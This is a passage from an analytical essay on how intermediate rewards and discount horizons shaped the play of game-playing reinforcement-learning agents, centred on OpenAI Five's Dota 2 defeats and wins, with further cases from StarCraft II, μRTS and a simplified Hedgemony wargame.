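With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win 25 minutes away is worth less than one creep, even with the factor of ten. The table also overstates the value of the win for most decisions, because it compares certain victory with certain defeat, and few decisions at minute 20 settle the game. A decision that raises the chance of winning by five percentage points is worth a twentieth of the value in the last column, which is about 190 units of gold at a horizon of 840 seconds and less than a third of a unit at 180 seconds.

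Even with a planning horizon of 840 seconds, some of the larger intermediate rewards can be worth as much as a later win. Gaining the Aegis at minute 20 earns each hero 5 × 0.36 = 1.8, while the difference between winning and losing at minute 45 is worth 1.68 at minute 20. The two rewards don't usually conflict, because the Aegis makes a win more likely. But if an opponent could force the agent to choose between them, the agent would get slightly more reward by taking the Aegis and losing.

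The short-sightedness matters less as the game goes on. At minute 40, with the win five minutes away, even an agent with a 180-second horizon and none of the other corrections would value the win at about 1,200 units of gold. By this calculation, problems are most likely in the middle of the game, when a team makes plans whose benefits come much later.

### Good play with a short horizon

An agent with a short horizon can still play well because the intermediate rewards guide it toward a win. It attacks a tower for the tower's own reward, then moves on to the next one, and eventually gets close enough to the ancient that the reward for winning affects its decisions. If the designers have chosen the intermediate rewards well, the agent wins even though the reward for winning had little influence on its decisions at minute 20.

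Intermediate rewards make it hard to tell from an agent's play how far ahead it looks. In 2018, OpenAI noticed that its agent gave up gold to group its heroes and attack towers, and took this as a sign that it was optimising over a long horizon. But destroying a tower gives each hero a reward of at least 2.25, the same as it would get for gaining 375 gold itself, so an agent that looked only a minute or two ahead would often make the same choice.

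The intermediate rewards sometimes encouraged a worse strategy. At one stage, all five heroes stayed together in a single lane and fought anyone who came. Berner and colleagues describe this as a trap with a higher short-term reward and a lower long-term one, since the team gives up the gold and experience in the other two lanes. They responded by adding another term to the reward. In training games, the program assigned each hero to a random set of lanes and deducted 0.15 for every second the hero spent outside them, so seven seconds in the wrong lane reduced the reward more than dying did. A later comparison with and without this penalty showed little benefit, so it may never have been necessary.

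### Training with longer horizons

OpenAI's horizons were already very long by the standards of the time. In June 2018, OpenAI reported raising the discount factor during training from 0.998 to 0.9997, which increased the half-life, the delay that halves a reward's value, from 46 seconds to five minutes. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO, the learning algorithm OpenAI used, was half a second. A half-life is about 69% of the horizon as defined here, so a five-minute half-life corresponds to a horizon of a little over seven minutes.

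During the training run that produced the final agent, the planning horizon increased from 60 seconds to 840. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) explain in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* that the high discount factor was meant to make the agent favour destroying towers and winning over short-term gains such as farming and kills.

It wasn't obvious that training could use such a setting, because the agent learned from slices of play no longer than 34 seconds. A decision at minute 20 and the win at minute 45 never appeared in the same slice. The agent therefore had to estimate, at the end of each slice, the return still to come. Over many games, these estimates carried the value of late rewards back to earlier decisions. If the estimates are poor, a longer horizon mostly adds noise.

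Berner and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon by taking a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continuing its training with horizons from 45 seconds to 12 minutes, including 180 seconds as a baseline. They measured how often each version beat the original agent. Longer horizons gave higher win rates, up to the longest they tried, though the gains became smaller.

This experiment changed the horizon but not the rewards, so it is the cleanest evidence that a short horizon made the agent lose games. But a longer horizon also makes the agent take into account rewards for towers and barracks five minutes in the future, and it could have improved for that reason. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the agent had been choosing gold over victory. The agent also played only against an earlier version of itself, which had trained on the same rewards.

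The gains from the longest horizons may not have mattered much. After beating the world champions, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch. It tracked Rerun's progress with TrueSkill, a rating computed from match results. Random play scores 0, and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. Rerun had reached 232 when OpenAI began to raise its horizon from 180 seconds to 360, compared with 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat the champions. Rerun later won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, without ever training at 840 seconds. Berner and colleagues conclude that the increase from 360 to 840 seconds was not important. The comparison isn't clean, because Rerun trained with the final game version and network throughout, while OpenAI Five had gone through more than 20 major changes to both.

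Susan Zhang, a member of the team, gave the horizon more weight after the agent lost to professionals in August 2018. In a WIRED article, *Pro-‘Dota 2’ Players Fend off Elon Musk’s AI Bots—for Now* (2018), she says that the bots look at most 14 minutes ahead and have no mechanism to plan further, and that this "definitely contributes" to their weak long-term strategy. Fourteen minutes is 840 seconds, so the agent that lost was not the one that would trade a win for a single coin. The 14 minutes is also not a hard limit, since a reward that far away keeps 37% of its value and one 25 minutes away keeps 17%.

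The horizon describes how far ahead rewards count in training, but an agent's actual plans may be much shorter. Raiman and colleagues looked for plans by training small networks to predict, from OpenAI Five's internal state, which buildings it would soon attack. They found evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In one game against the champions, the networks predicted an attack on the middle towers 55 seconds before OpenAI Five was about to take them. But the method would have struggled to detect much longer plans, because it discounted future events with a horizon of two minutes.

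### Changing the weights instead

The other obvious remedy is to make the intermediate rewards smaller. OpenAI did this overnight between its two defeats in August 2018, hoping the agent would focus more on winning, as OpenAI's Filip Wolski explained in The Register's *Game over, machines* (2018). The agent had a day or less to train on the new rewards, so the second defeat is weak evidence against the idea.

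Cutting the intermediate rewards seems to have much less effect than lengthening the horizon. Halving every intermediate reward doubles the relative value of the win, while raising the horizon from 180 to 840 seconds multiplies the value of a win 25 minutes away by about 700. But at 840 seconds the win and the Aegis are nearly equal in value, so a moderate cut could change which is worth more to the agent.

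An accidental discovery gives more direct evidence that the shaped reward didn't fully match the goal of winning. While debugging, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero. The changed agent won about 55% of its games against the original, but its shaped reward stayed about the same. Berner and colleagues believe this is why training had never found the improvement, since training favors only changes that raise the reward. They couldn't explain why setting the parameters to zero helped when changing them in other random directions always made the agent worse.

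### Rewarding only the win

OpenAI also tried removing the intermediate rewards, first in a simpler version of Dota with one hero on each side. Its usual agent for that game received rewards for kills and for killing blows on creeps, among other things. The experimental agent received a reward only for winning or losing. According to OpenAI, this agent trained about ten times more slowly and stopped improving for a while partway through. It reached a TrueSkill of 70, the level of semi-professional players, while OpenAI's best one-against-one bot had 90.

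OpenAI listed this among its surprising findings because the agent did so well. Another finding on the list concerns creep blocking, a standard trick in which a player slows down their own creeps by standing in their way. OpenAI had used a special reward to teach it to its one-against-one bot, but a two-against-two agent that a team member left training while he was on holiday learned it without that reward.

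The full-team experiment was small compared with the main training run. The agent again received a reward only for the result and reached a TrueSkill of 155. This rating uses the full-team scale, so it can't be compared with the 70 above. A hand-written program that can beat beginners but not amateurs scores about 100, and the agent beat it consistently. The agent needed far more games than the baseline with intermediate rewards. Berner and colleagues watched it play and thought it was weaker at the beginning of games but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. One would expect this when the result is the only feedback, because the last fights are most clearly connected to it.

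The two runs also differed in their horizons, which were one hour for the win-only agent and 180 seconds for the baseline. OpenAI could hardly have used the same horizon for both. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win 45 minutes away keeps about three ten-millionths of its value, which leaves almost nothing to learn from in the opening. With a one-hour horizon, it keeps 47%.

This makes it unclear how much of the slow learning came from the missing rewards. A very long horizon may itself slow a beginner's learning by making credit assignment harder. Berner and colleagues ran their own horizon experiment on a trained agent because they expected only skilled agents to plan long-term. The longer horizon may also have helped, for instance in the coordinated fights. Training another agent with the intermediate rewards and a one-hour horizon would have separated the two effects.

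Both experiments measured how fast the agent learned and how strong it became, but not how exploitable it was, so they don't show whether an agent rewarded only for winning is harder to bait. TrueSkill is a poor measure of exploitability. For full teams, OpenAI computed it from games against 83 fixed reference agents, most of them earlier versions of OpenAI Five. Those agents had trained on the shaped rewards, and none had trained specifically to beat the agent under test. If intermediate rewards had left them all with the same weakness, they would have been poor at exploiting it in other agents, just as the self-play partners in the guard-or-farm game failed to attack because they were farming. A proper test would have frozen the win-only agent and a shaped agent of similar strength, then trained a new adversary against each.

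## How people beat OpenAI's Dota bots

OpenAI never reported training an adversary to beat its Dota agents, but thousands of people looked for the agents' weaknesses by hand. How they won is some evidence of whether intermediate rewards caused those weaknesses.

### The one-against-one bot of 2017

OpenAI's first public Dota agent played one-on-one matches, which a player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the agent received rewards for winning and for basic measures such as its health and its killing blows on creeps. In August 2017, the agent beat several of the world's best players. One of them, Sumail, lost all six of his games and called it unbeatable, but then won two of three games against the previous day's version.

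The professional player Pajkatt had already won a game that week by buying an item called a magic wand unusually early. The wand gains a charge when an enemy casts a spell in view of its owner, who can use the charges to recover health. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight and then healed himself. According to OpenAI, the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never met an opponent with an early wand.

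The bot took this bait because it misjudged its chances of winning the fight. The reward function wasn't at fault, since winning the fight would have helped the bot win the game. OpenAI responded by adding Pajkatt's choice of items to the ones that agents could use in training. Three days later, Sumail noticed that the bot was casting spells from where he couldn't see it, which stops an opponent's wand from charging. OpenAI's staff hadn't known about that rule. The bot had probably learned to do this because its training opponents now carried wands.

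Through self-play, the bot also learned to bait its opponents. In a test that week, it kept losing health at the start of the game, and OpenAI considered going back to an older version. The bot was tempting its copies to attack too aggressively. Although it received a reward for health, it had learned to give some up for a later advantage. With more self-play, the copies learned to counter the trick. In the meantime, OpenAI used the older version for the opening and the new one for the rest of the game.

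OpenAI then let visitors at a tournament play more than 1,000 games against the bot and try to beat it by any means. They found three methods that worked:

- **Drawing away its creeps.** The bot's creeps appear behind its front tower. A player can stand there as they appear, get them to give chase and lead them off, then return for the next group, until dozens of creeps are following the player around the map. The bot's lane is then empty, so the player's own creeps can reach the tower and gradually wear it down.
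- **Outrunning it.** Two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, make the player much faster than the bot at the start of the game. This allows a quick first kill, and the player then has to use the head start to get a second.
- **Killing it immediately.** The bot's hero and the player's both have a spell called raze, which hits a small area at a set distance. Several very skilled players killed the bot at experience level 1 by landing three to five razes in quick succession.

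Intermediate rewards don't explain well why any of these methods worked. In the first method, the bot would have earned rewards for defending the tower, because it could land killing blows on the creeps attacking it. The bot could conceivably have kept collecting killing blows while the tower slowly fell, but OpenAI's simpler explanation is that it became confused in situations very different from those it had trained on. Drawing away creeps only works after many repetitions, so an agent exploring at random would be unlikely to discover it, and its copies would never have to defend against it. The other two methods are fast attacks that the bot failed to survive, and nothing suggests that it was pursuing some other reward at the time.

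OpenAI expected it could fix all three the same way as the wand, by including them in training. It didn't think this would be enough for the full game, where a team of five can do many more things that an agent has never seen.

### The defeats of August 2018

A year later, OpenAI Five was playing the full-team game. The match list published by Berner and colleagues includes these games from August to October 2018:

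| Date | Opponent | Wins (minutes) | Losses (minutes) | Couriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Commentators and former professionals | 22, 25 | 36 | One per hero |
| 9 August | Team Secret | 17 | 49, 39 | One per hero |
| 22 August | paiN Gaming | none | 52 | One per team |
| 23 August | Chinese professionals | none | 46 | One per team |
| 5 October | Team Lithium | 49, 48, 32 | none | One per team |

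The loss on 5 August is weak evidence about the agent's training, because OpenAI let the audience choose OpenAI Five's heroes for that game and the audience deliberately picked a bad combination (OpenAI, 2018). Before play began, the agent estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%.

The other defeats have more in common. In August, OpenAI Five won only games that lasted 25 minutes or less. This fits Berner and colleagues' description of early versions of the agent, which sought large group fights instead of building up resources for later. If they got ahead, they often won in under 20 minutes, but if their opponents avoided early fights, they fell behind and had no way to recover. Team Secret, then ranked fourth on the professional circuit, seems to have worked this out during its match. OpenAI's Greg Brockman tweeted that OpenAI Five had won the first game while Secret was adjusting to its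 style.

The two public defeats came at The International, Dota's annual championship. The first was to paiN Gaming, a Brazilian team already knocked out of the tournament. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018) reports that OpenAI Five began to win more fights and collect more gold about a third of the way into the game. But it gradually lost its towers, and after paiN killed all its heroes in the last battle, nobody was left to defend its ancient. OpenAI Five finished with 45 kills to paiN's 41, according to Synced's *Revenge of the Nerds! Humans Beat Bots at Dota 2 International* (2018).

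The agent also kept returning to Roshan, the powerful monster whose death gives a team the Aegis. The Verge's *Humans grab victory in first of three Dota 2 matches against OpenAI* (2018) describes this as an unusual fixation. Sometimes it gained key heroes an extra life, but at other times it left OpenAI Five's territory undefended, and paiN took advantage. The Register reported that the heroes lingered outside Roshan's lair, which gave the other team time to attack towers.

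The Chinese team won the next day by a different method. One player spent the game gathering resources while the other four kept OpenAI Five busy. By the end, that player's hero was strong enough to help destroy OpenAI Five. The Verge's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence* (2018) reports that the agent didn't seem to detect this. Mike Cook, an AI and games researcher, told The Verge that the strategy is natural for human players but "extreme long-term planning" for bots.

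### Was the agent drawn to Roshan by its rewards?

The paiN game looks like the clearest case of an agent neglecting its base for an intermediate reward. In the reward function OpenAI published in 2019, the Aegis was worth as much as winning. However, the list of rewards OpenAI published in 2018 doesn't include the Aegis, so this reward may not have existed when the agent played paiN. Berner and colleagues say they made only minor changes to the rewards after the start of the project, so it could also have existed by then. Their table of changes to the system leaves out adjustments to reward weights, so it doesn't show whether the reward was in place for that game.

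Even without a reward for the Aegis, the agent would have earned some reward for killing Roshan, because he also gives gold. But there are other plausible explanations for the visits.

One possible explanation is that the agent was checking whether Roshan was there. He returns some time after he dies, and OpenAI didn't give the agent any information about the timing until 3 October 2018. In August, it had to work out the time from its own memory or go and look. Checking would explain the lingering outside the lair better than a reward for killing him does.

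OpenAI had also made Roshan easier to kill in training. Early agents were no match for him, and OpenAI worried that they would learn never to approach him, even once they were strong enough. It therefore set his health at random in each training game, anywhere from zero to the full amount. This may have left the agent too keen to visit him in real games, where he always has full health. (The final version of the agent received Roshan's maximum health as an input, so it could have learned to tell the difference.)

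Human teams also fight Roshan, because the Aegis helps them win. The agent's mistake was going at the wrong times, which any of these explanations could account for. To find out whether the reward was responsible, OpenAI would have had to remove it, retrain the agent and see whether the badly timed visits stopped, but it reported no such experiment.

The reward function may explain why the agent let one Chinese player grow so strong. OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, so under the published weights, 5,000 gold for one enemy reduced OpenAI Five's reward by exactly as much as 1,000 gold for each of the five. The danger of concentrating gold on one hero would affect the reward only later, through lost fights and buildings.

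Berner and colleagues report that later versions of the agent still learned to concentrate resources on their strongest heroes, as human teams do. The rewards for gold were much the same, so more training could apparently make up for the blind spot. However, by late November 2018, OpenAI had raised team spirit, another part of the reward function, to its maximum, so a hero no longer lost any reward by leaving gold to a teammate.

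### What OpenAI's staff thought had gone wrong

Members of the OpenAI Five team disagreed about whether the agent looked too far ahead or not far enough. Susan Zhang thought its limited horizon had contributed to its weak strategy. After the paiN game, Jonathan Raiman told Synced that the agent put long-term goals ahead of short-term rewards, and that this might have lost it gold early in the game.

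If Raiman was right, the intermediate rewards had too little influence, and reducing them would have made things worse. OpenAI did cut them overnight, but there was too little training time to test this.

Brockman is often cited on the other side. The Verge's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 AI steamrolls world champion e-sports team with back-to-back victories* (2019) paraphrases him as saying that OpenAI Five favours strategies with short-term gains and is poor at long-term planning. The remark concerns a game in April 2019 that OpenAI Five won, though Player.One (2019) presents it as a statement about AI in general. In its coverage of the 2018 defeats, The Verge reported that Brockman disagreed with a researcher who thought long-term planning would need new kinds of systems.

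The two men were therefore talking about different games, played by versions of the agent with very different amounts of training. Both could be right, because an agent can neglect early gold and still plan badly for the end of the game. Neither man offered an experiment, and their remarks don't establish that the agent preferred some intermediate reward to winning.

OpenAI's official account, *The International 2018* (2018), doesn't mention the rewards. It says that the agent needed more training and bug fixes, and that OpenAI needed to remove the remaining scripted logic. Hand-written rules still controlled item purchases and the courier, which delivers items, and training couldn't correct mistakes in these rules. Synced listed bad item choices among the agent's errors against paiN, and those would have come from the script, not the learned policy.

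The rules had also just changed. Until mid-August, each hero had its own courier, which enemies couldn't kill. The couriers brought a constant supply of healing items, so OpenAI Five's heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. This had led the agent to develop its high-pressure style. Six days before OpenAI published its account, it began training the agent with one courier that the whole team shared and enemies could kill. It had moved the training to a newer version of Dota the day before.

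Raiman suspected that the agent hadn't fully adapted to the new courier rule, while OpenAI said it didn't believe the courier had caused the defeats. The match list gives OpenAI some support, because Team Secret beat the agent twice on 9 August, when every hero still had a courier. The new rule may have weakened the agent, but the agent already had trouble with long games.

OpenAI's preparations may have made things worse. Berner and colleagues admit that in the last few days they tried risky changes to the training settings, hoping for a surprising improvement. They later concluded that human intuition under time pressure is a poor way to choose such settings.

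The games against Team Lithium in October are the best evidence that more training was what the agent needed. OpenAI Five won all three, with one courier and on the same version of Dota as in its two defeats at The International. Two of the games used the heroes that the organisers had chosen for The International, and both lasted more than 48 minutes. OpenAI had kept the intermediate rewards, but it had trained the agent for six more weeks, doubled the size of its memory network and, two days before the games, added the timing of Roshan's return. We can't tell which of these changes mattered most, and Lithium may have been an easier opponent than paiN. But the games suggest that an agent with intermediate rewards could learn to win a long game under the new rules.

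### Training under more varied conditions

The wand had shown that an agent could be helpless against a strategy it had never seen. OpenAI's general remedy was to vary the training games at random. Berner and colleagues hoped this would prepare the agent for the range of human strategies and help it discover skills it would otherwise be unlikely to find.

Besides Roshan's health, OpenAI varied which heroes played and their starting level, gold, armour, speed and other attributes. It also randomly removed items from each hero's shopping list and added others that human players often buy for that hero. This extended the wand fix to items in general, since the agent now met opponents with many unusual combinations of items. The agent also played one game in five against older versions of itself, so that it wouldn't forget how to beat strategies that its latest version no longer used. Berner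 and colleagues don't give dates for most of these measures, and some were probably in place before the 2018 defeats.

These measures changed the situations the agent met much more than its opponents' behaviour. A copy with odd items and extra armour has still learned the same habits from the same rewards. If OpenAI Five tends to start large group fights, its training opponents will too, and the agent will get little practice against a team that refuses to fight. Older versions don't help much, since their tendency to fight in groups was even stronger.

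### The match against the world champions

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two games lasting 38 and 21 minutes, though a ranking based on tournament results had OG 11th at the time (Irpan, 2019). According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG tried to exploit the agent in the first game by choosing heroes to target what it thought were weaknesses, including trouble with early surprise attacks and with randomness.

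In that game, OpenAI Five repeatedly used buybacks, paying gold to revive dead heroes immediately. Human players usually save buybacks for later in the game. Brockman tweeted during the match that he had seen the same thing in test games, where the humans laughed when the bots bought back and then lost.

The agent's rewards may well have encouraged this habit. Under the published reward function, a hero keeps the reward for gaining gold even after spending it, so a buyback doesn't directly reduce the agent's reward, and the revived hero can start earning rewards again at once. The agent still had a reason to save gold, because better equipment would earn it more reward later. But spending early was effective against the best human players it had faced, so if the rewards did encourage it, the agent's preference for short-term gains wasn't always a weakness.

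OpenAI (2019) attributes the agent's improvement since its 2018 defeats to training with eight times as much computation. The later agent had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota, compared with 10,000 at The International. It won 99.9% of its games against the 2018 version, but this overstates the improvement because both played on a newer release of Dota that only the later agent had trained on.

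Too little training is therefore the best-supported explanation for the 2018 defeats. The rewards may also have contributed, because a better-trained agent may have been strong enough to win despite them.

### 42 defeats in 7,257 games

OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its one-against-one bot, and it wanted to know whether they could also beat OpenAI Five. From 18 to 21 April 2019, it let anyone on the internet play against the agent. OpenAI Five won 7,215 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. But human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes before play had properly begun. Excluding those games, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

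It took 459 games for a human team to beat the bot, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Brockman told GamesBeat that the Dota community had worked together to list the agent's weaknesses, and that nobody had found an exploit as easy to carry out as those that work on hand-written game bots. This seems broadly fair, since players were sharing ideas on Reddit and Discord, yet only 29 of 3,193 teams won, most of whose members were among the best players in the world.

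However, one team won ten games in a row, nearly a quarter of all human victories. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so this team had probably found a strategy that beat OpenAI Five most of the time.

According to ONE Esports, the players used a method called split-pushing, in which they spread out across the map and attacked OpenAI Five's buildings in different lanes instead of meeting it in a group fight. If the agent sent heroes to stop one player, that player could escape while the others kept attacking. The players also used invisibility to escape ambushes or to attack a building and disappear.

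The obvious counter to split-pushing is to group all five heroes and destroy the enemy base first. The human team prevented this by killing OpenAI Five's creeps before they got near its base. Buildings in Dota take much less damage when the attacking team has no creeps nearby, so OpenAI Five's heroes couldn't break through. Meanwhile, the human players bought items that do extra damage to buildings. They destroyed the ancient quickly once it was exposed, and OpenAI Five was slow to defend it.

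This resembles the creep trick of 2017. In both cases, the players avoided the fights the agent was good at, deprived it of its creeps, and then won by attacking its buildings.

### Did intermediate rewards make split-pushing work?

People don't seem to have beaten OpenAI Five by exploiting its intermediate rewards directly. The published reward function penalised the bots for every tower they lost. Losing the three towers that guard one lane reduced each hero's reward by 9.75 before the adjustment for game time, as much as if every enemy hero had gained 1,625 gold. Losing the barracks, the ancient and the game brought further penalties. Unless the agent was far ahead in gold or was destroying buildings just as fast, it would have earned more reward by defending. The penalties also came as soon as the towers fell, so even an agent with a short horizon had a reason to protect them.

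Part of the problem was scripted logic. Players normally counter invisible heroes by buying items that reveal them, but OpenAI Five bought items from a fixed, scripted list, whatever its opponents did. Brockman acknowledged in a tweet that "scripted components are a clear weakness that won't change with training". But he counted dealing with invisibility among the things the agent could still learn, so he evidently didn't think the script fully explained the problem.

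The rest is probably due to the opponents in self-play. Even the final agent relied heavily on large group fights, so when it trained against copies of itself, it would rarely have had to defend several places at once against a team that kept running away.

The rewards may still have affected the agent indirectly, through the copies of itself it trained against, as the farming bonus did in the guard-or-farm game. Berner and colleagues think the rewards likely influenced OpenAI Five's style of play. If the rewards taught every copy to prefer group fights, the agent had no split-pushing opponents to learn to defend against.

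OpenAI could have trained OpenAI Five against split-pushers without changing the rewards, to see whether practice was enough to fix the weakness, as it seems to have been with the wand. It could also have trained agents with a reward only for winning and checked whether they discovered split-pushing, which would have shown whether the original rewards had kept the strategy out of self-play. OpenAI stopped training OpenAI Five on 22 April 2019, the day after the public games ended, and has not reported either experiment.

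## StarCraft II and smaller strategy games: scoring points instead of winning

Few researchers can afford to train an agent as large as OpenAI Five several times to compare reward functions. Researchers have instead used smaller agents and simpler games, training one version of an agent on points and another on wins and losses, then comparing what the two learned.

### StarCraft II: neither reward produced a win

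In StarCraft II, two players mine resources, construct buildings and raise armies. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (*StarCraft II*, 2017) released software for training agents on the game and tried it with two reward functions. One gave 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The other used the score the game shows players at the end, which adds up a player's unspent resources, upgrades, units and buildings. Under this second function, the agent's reward at each step was the change in its score.

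Mining raises the score, and losing units or buildings lowers it. Building an army leaves it unchanged, because the player only swaps resources for units. Destroying the enemy doesn't change it either, since only the player's own possessions count. Without discounting, an agent's total reward is therefore its final score minus its starting score, regardless of who wins. This is like the guard-or-farm game if the agent never had to pay back its gold and got no reward for winning.

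Vinyals and colleagues trained the agents against the easiest of the game's ten built-in opponents and declared each game a tie if it reached 30 minutes. They tried three network designs, with 100 training runs per method. No agent learned to win a single game with either reward.

Most score agents kept their starting workers mining and built nothing else. The best win/loss agent learned to use its faction's ability to lift buildings off the ground and move them out of the enemy's reach. The built-in opponent then struggled to finish the game in time, so the agent often got 0 instead of −1.

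Both habits make sense given the rewards, but the agents trained on the score were also bad at raising it. More workers would have brought in more resources, yet in a separate exercise that rewarded only resource collection, just one of the best agents learned to build more of them. A skilled agent trained on the score would probably need an army too, because an enemy who destroys its base lowers its score. The idle mining therefore came at least partly from weak learning, and the experiment doesn't show how such an agent would play.

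### Learning from a helper that collects the points

μRTS is a much simpler game of the same kind, made for research. Workers on a small grid gather resources and build barracks, which produce combat units. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *Action Guidance*, used it to test a way of keeping the fast learning that intermediate rewards bring without giving those rewards to the agent they wanted to train.

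This main agent receives only the true reward. A second agent, the helper, receives the shaped reward. They train together as follows:

1. At each step of the game, one of the two agents chooses the action. At first, the helper chooses 95% of the time.
2. Both agents learn from the same games, but each learns from its own reward.
3. Each agent has to learn partly from actions that the other one chose. The method weights such an action by how likely the learning agent was to choose it, compared with the agent that did. If the helper attacks with a probability of 50% and the main agent would have done so with a probability of 10%, the attack counts for a fifth as much in the main agent's training. A limit on these weights keeps any one update from changing the agent too much.
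4. After 800,000 or 2 million steps, the helper's share of the choices starts to fall. It reaches zero after another 1 million steps in the "short adaptation" version and 7 million in the "long adaptation" version. In a "mixed" version, it stops at 50%.

The helper steers the early games towards situations where the main agent can earn its reward. The main agent can then learn what leads to a win without ever being rewarded for gathering resources. The method allows several helpers, but Huang and Ontañón used only one.

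The experiments covered three tasks: attacking enemy units, producing combat units and defeating an opponent that plays mostly at random. For the last task, the true reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The shaped reward gave 5 for a win and 7 for each combat unit, so one unit was worth more than winning. It also gave 1 for each worker produced, each attack, each resource harvested and each delivery of resources, plus smaller amounts for constructing buildings and approaching the enemy base.

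The results below are averages of the true reward over ten training runs. The last column shows the share of games won minus the share lost. Where there are two figures, the second comes from a variant that skipped updates on batches of play containing no reward.

| Training | Attacks | Combat units | Defeating the random opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-only or other true reward | 3.30 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | −0.07 / −0.05 |
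| Shaped reward | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Guided, short adaptation | 11.00 / 11.00 | 2.95 / 9.48 | −0.06 / −0.05 |
| Guided, long adaptation | 11.00 / 11.00 | 8.31 / 6.96 | 0.11 / 0.52 |
| Guided, mixed | 11.00 / 10.67 | 9.67 / 9.36 | 0.40 / 0.30 |

Shaping helped a lot on the first two tasks, where agents with only the true reward learned little or nothing. Against the random opponent, the shaped agents did only slightly better than the win-only agents. The best guided version did much better than both, but it was the best of six, and its results varied widely between runs. The two versions with a short adaptation period did no better than win-only training.

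Huang and Ontañón describe a shaped agent that built workers, barracks and combat units but still hadn't won by time step 6,000, while a guided agent was about to win at time step 440. They say the shaped agents' habits earned a high shaped reward, which is very plausible given how much reward a combat unit earns. But their results table gives only the true reward, so it doesn't show how much more intermediate reward the shaped agents collected, if any.

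In the task of producing combat units, the shaped agents and the guided agents with short adaptation and skipped updates produced almost the same number of units on average. However, the shaped agents harvested all the resources before they started on combat units, probably because harvesting was the easiest reward to find. In one example, a shaped agent had three combat units by time step 1,410, while a guided agent had three by time step 890. Huang and Ontañón point out that the guided agent would be better prepared for an early attack. An opponent could exploit this kind of weakness, but the task rewarded only the number of units, and playing against a random opponent in the other task did not test it.

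After a long adaptation period, the guided agents also harvested everything first, although they were never rewarded for harvesting. They had learned from the helper's games for so long that they played like the helper. A shorter period would give the main agent more freedom to find a better strategy, but on the hardest task it provided too little help.

### A competition winner and its reward schedule

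Hand-written programs won most of the early μRTS competitions. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) used shaped rewards to train an agent that beat every past competition program they tested, but only on a single map. Goodfriend (2024) built on their work in *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS*. In 2023, his agent, RAISocketAI, became the first agent trained by deep reinforcement learning to win the competition.

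RAISocketAI used three rewards. One was a shaped reward similar to the earlier agent's, with more for combat units that take longer to build. Another was for winning or losing, and the last was based on the difference in cost between the two sides' units. Their influence changed over 300 million training steps:

| Millions of steps | Shaped reward | Win or loss | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 90 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
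| 150 to 180 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 240 to 300 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Between these periods, the weights changed gradually.

Goodfriend also gave the rewards different discount factors, which avoids some of the trouble that OpenAI Five had with its horizon. The factor was 0.99 for the shaped reward and 0.999 for the other two, which gave horizons of 100 and 1,000 steps respectively. The agent can learn simple skills from rewards that come soon after its actions, while a win 500 steps away still has about 61% of its value.

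Goodfriend did not compare this schedule with fixed weights or with a win-only reward from the start, so the competition result doesn't show that the schedule helped. He mentions only that the unit-cost reward had not helped train the main model. He attributes the result mainly to later rounds of training against strong opponents and on particular maps.

The effect of those opponents is easier to see. After its first 300 million steps, all spent playing itself, the agent won 91% of its games against a standard set of programs, but only 20% against CoacAI, the 2020 competition winner. The reward was by then almost entirely for winning, so removing the intermediate rewards had not fixed this weakness, though sixty million steps may have been too few to undo earlier habits. Goodfriend then had the agent practise against CoacAI and Mayari, the 2021 winner, and it came to beat each of them about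 90% of the time. He also made small changes to the network and to the rules for excluding useless actions, but practice is the most likely reason for such a large improvement.

After the competition, Goodfriend tried to do without intermediate rewards. He first trained agents to copy games played by Mayari, then improved them with a reward only for winning or losing. In a test against four programs, they won 88% of their games, the same share as RAISocketAI. Training took about 72 days on a single graphics processor, compared with 70 for RAISocketAI, so imitation replaced the hand-written rewards but didn't save computation.

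The win-only training also created a new weakness. On one map, the agents that had only learned to copy Mayari won all 20 games against POLightRush, the 2017 competition winner. After the win-only training, they lost all 20. Their training opponents on maps of that size had included Mayari, CoacAI and copies of the agent, but not POLightRush. Goodfriend doesn't explain the losses, but too narrow a range of opponents would explain them. Intermediate rewards could not have caused them, because this training didn't use any.

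### When both sides stop fighting

Rewards can also go wrong by making both players prefer peace. In *MiniHedgemony*, Wang and Soatto describe an example from a Stanford course project. The project reports limited detail, but it compares different rewards while keeping the rest of the game the same.

Wang and Soatto simplified Hedgemony, a wargame from the research organisation RAND about dividing limited defence resources. An attacker and a defender with different aims choose their actions at the same time over 20 turns, and neither sees everything the other is doing. Each side first trained for 150 million steps against a hand-written opponent. The two sides then took turns training against saved earlier versions of each other.

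The students compared the game's own scoring with two modified rewards. One made bad outcomes count more, to imitate a player who dislikes losses. The other penalized the agent for unnecessary or resource-intensive actions.

With the game's own scoring, later agents consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. Wang and Soatto tracked the agents with Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games. The attackers' ratings rose from below 300 to nearly 1,600, and the defenders' from about 1,000 to nearly 2,000. With the modified rewards, agents became passive and more games ran out of time. In several runs, both sides learned to preserve their scores instead of competing.

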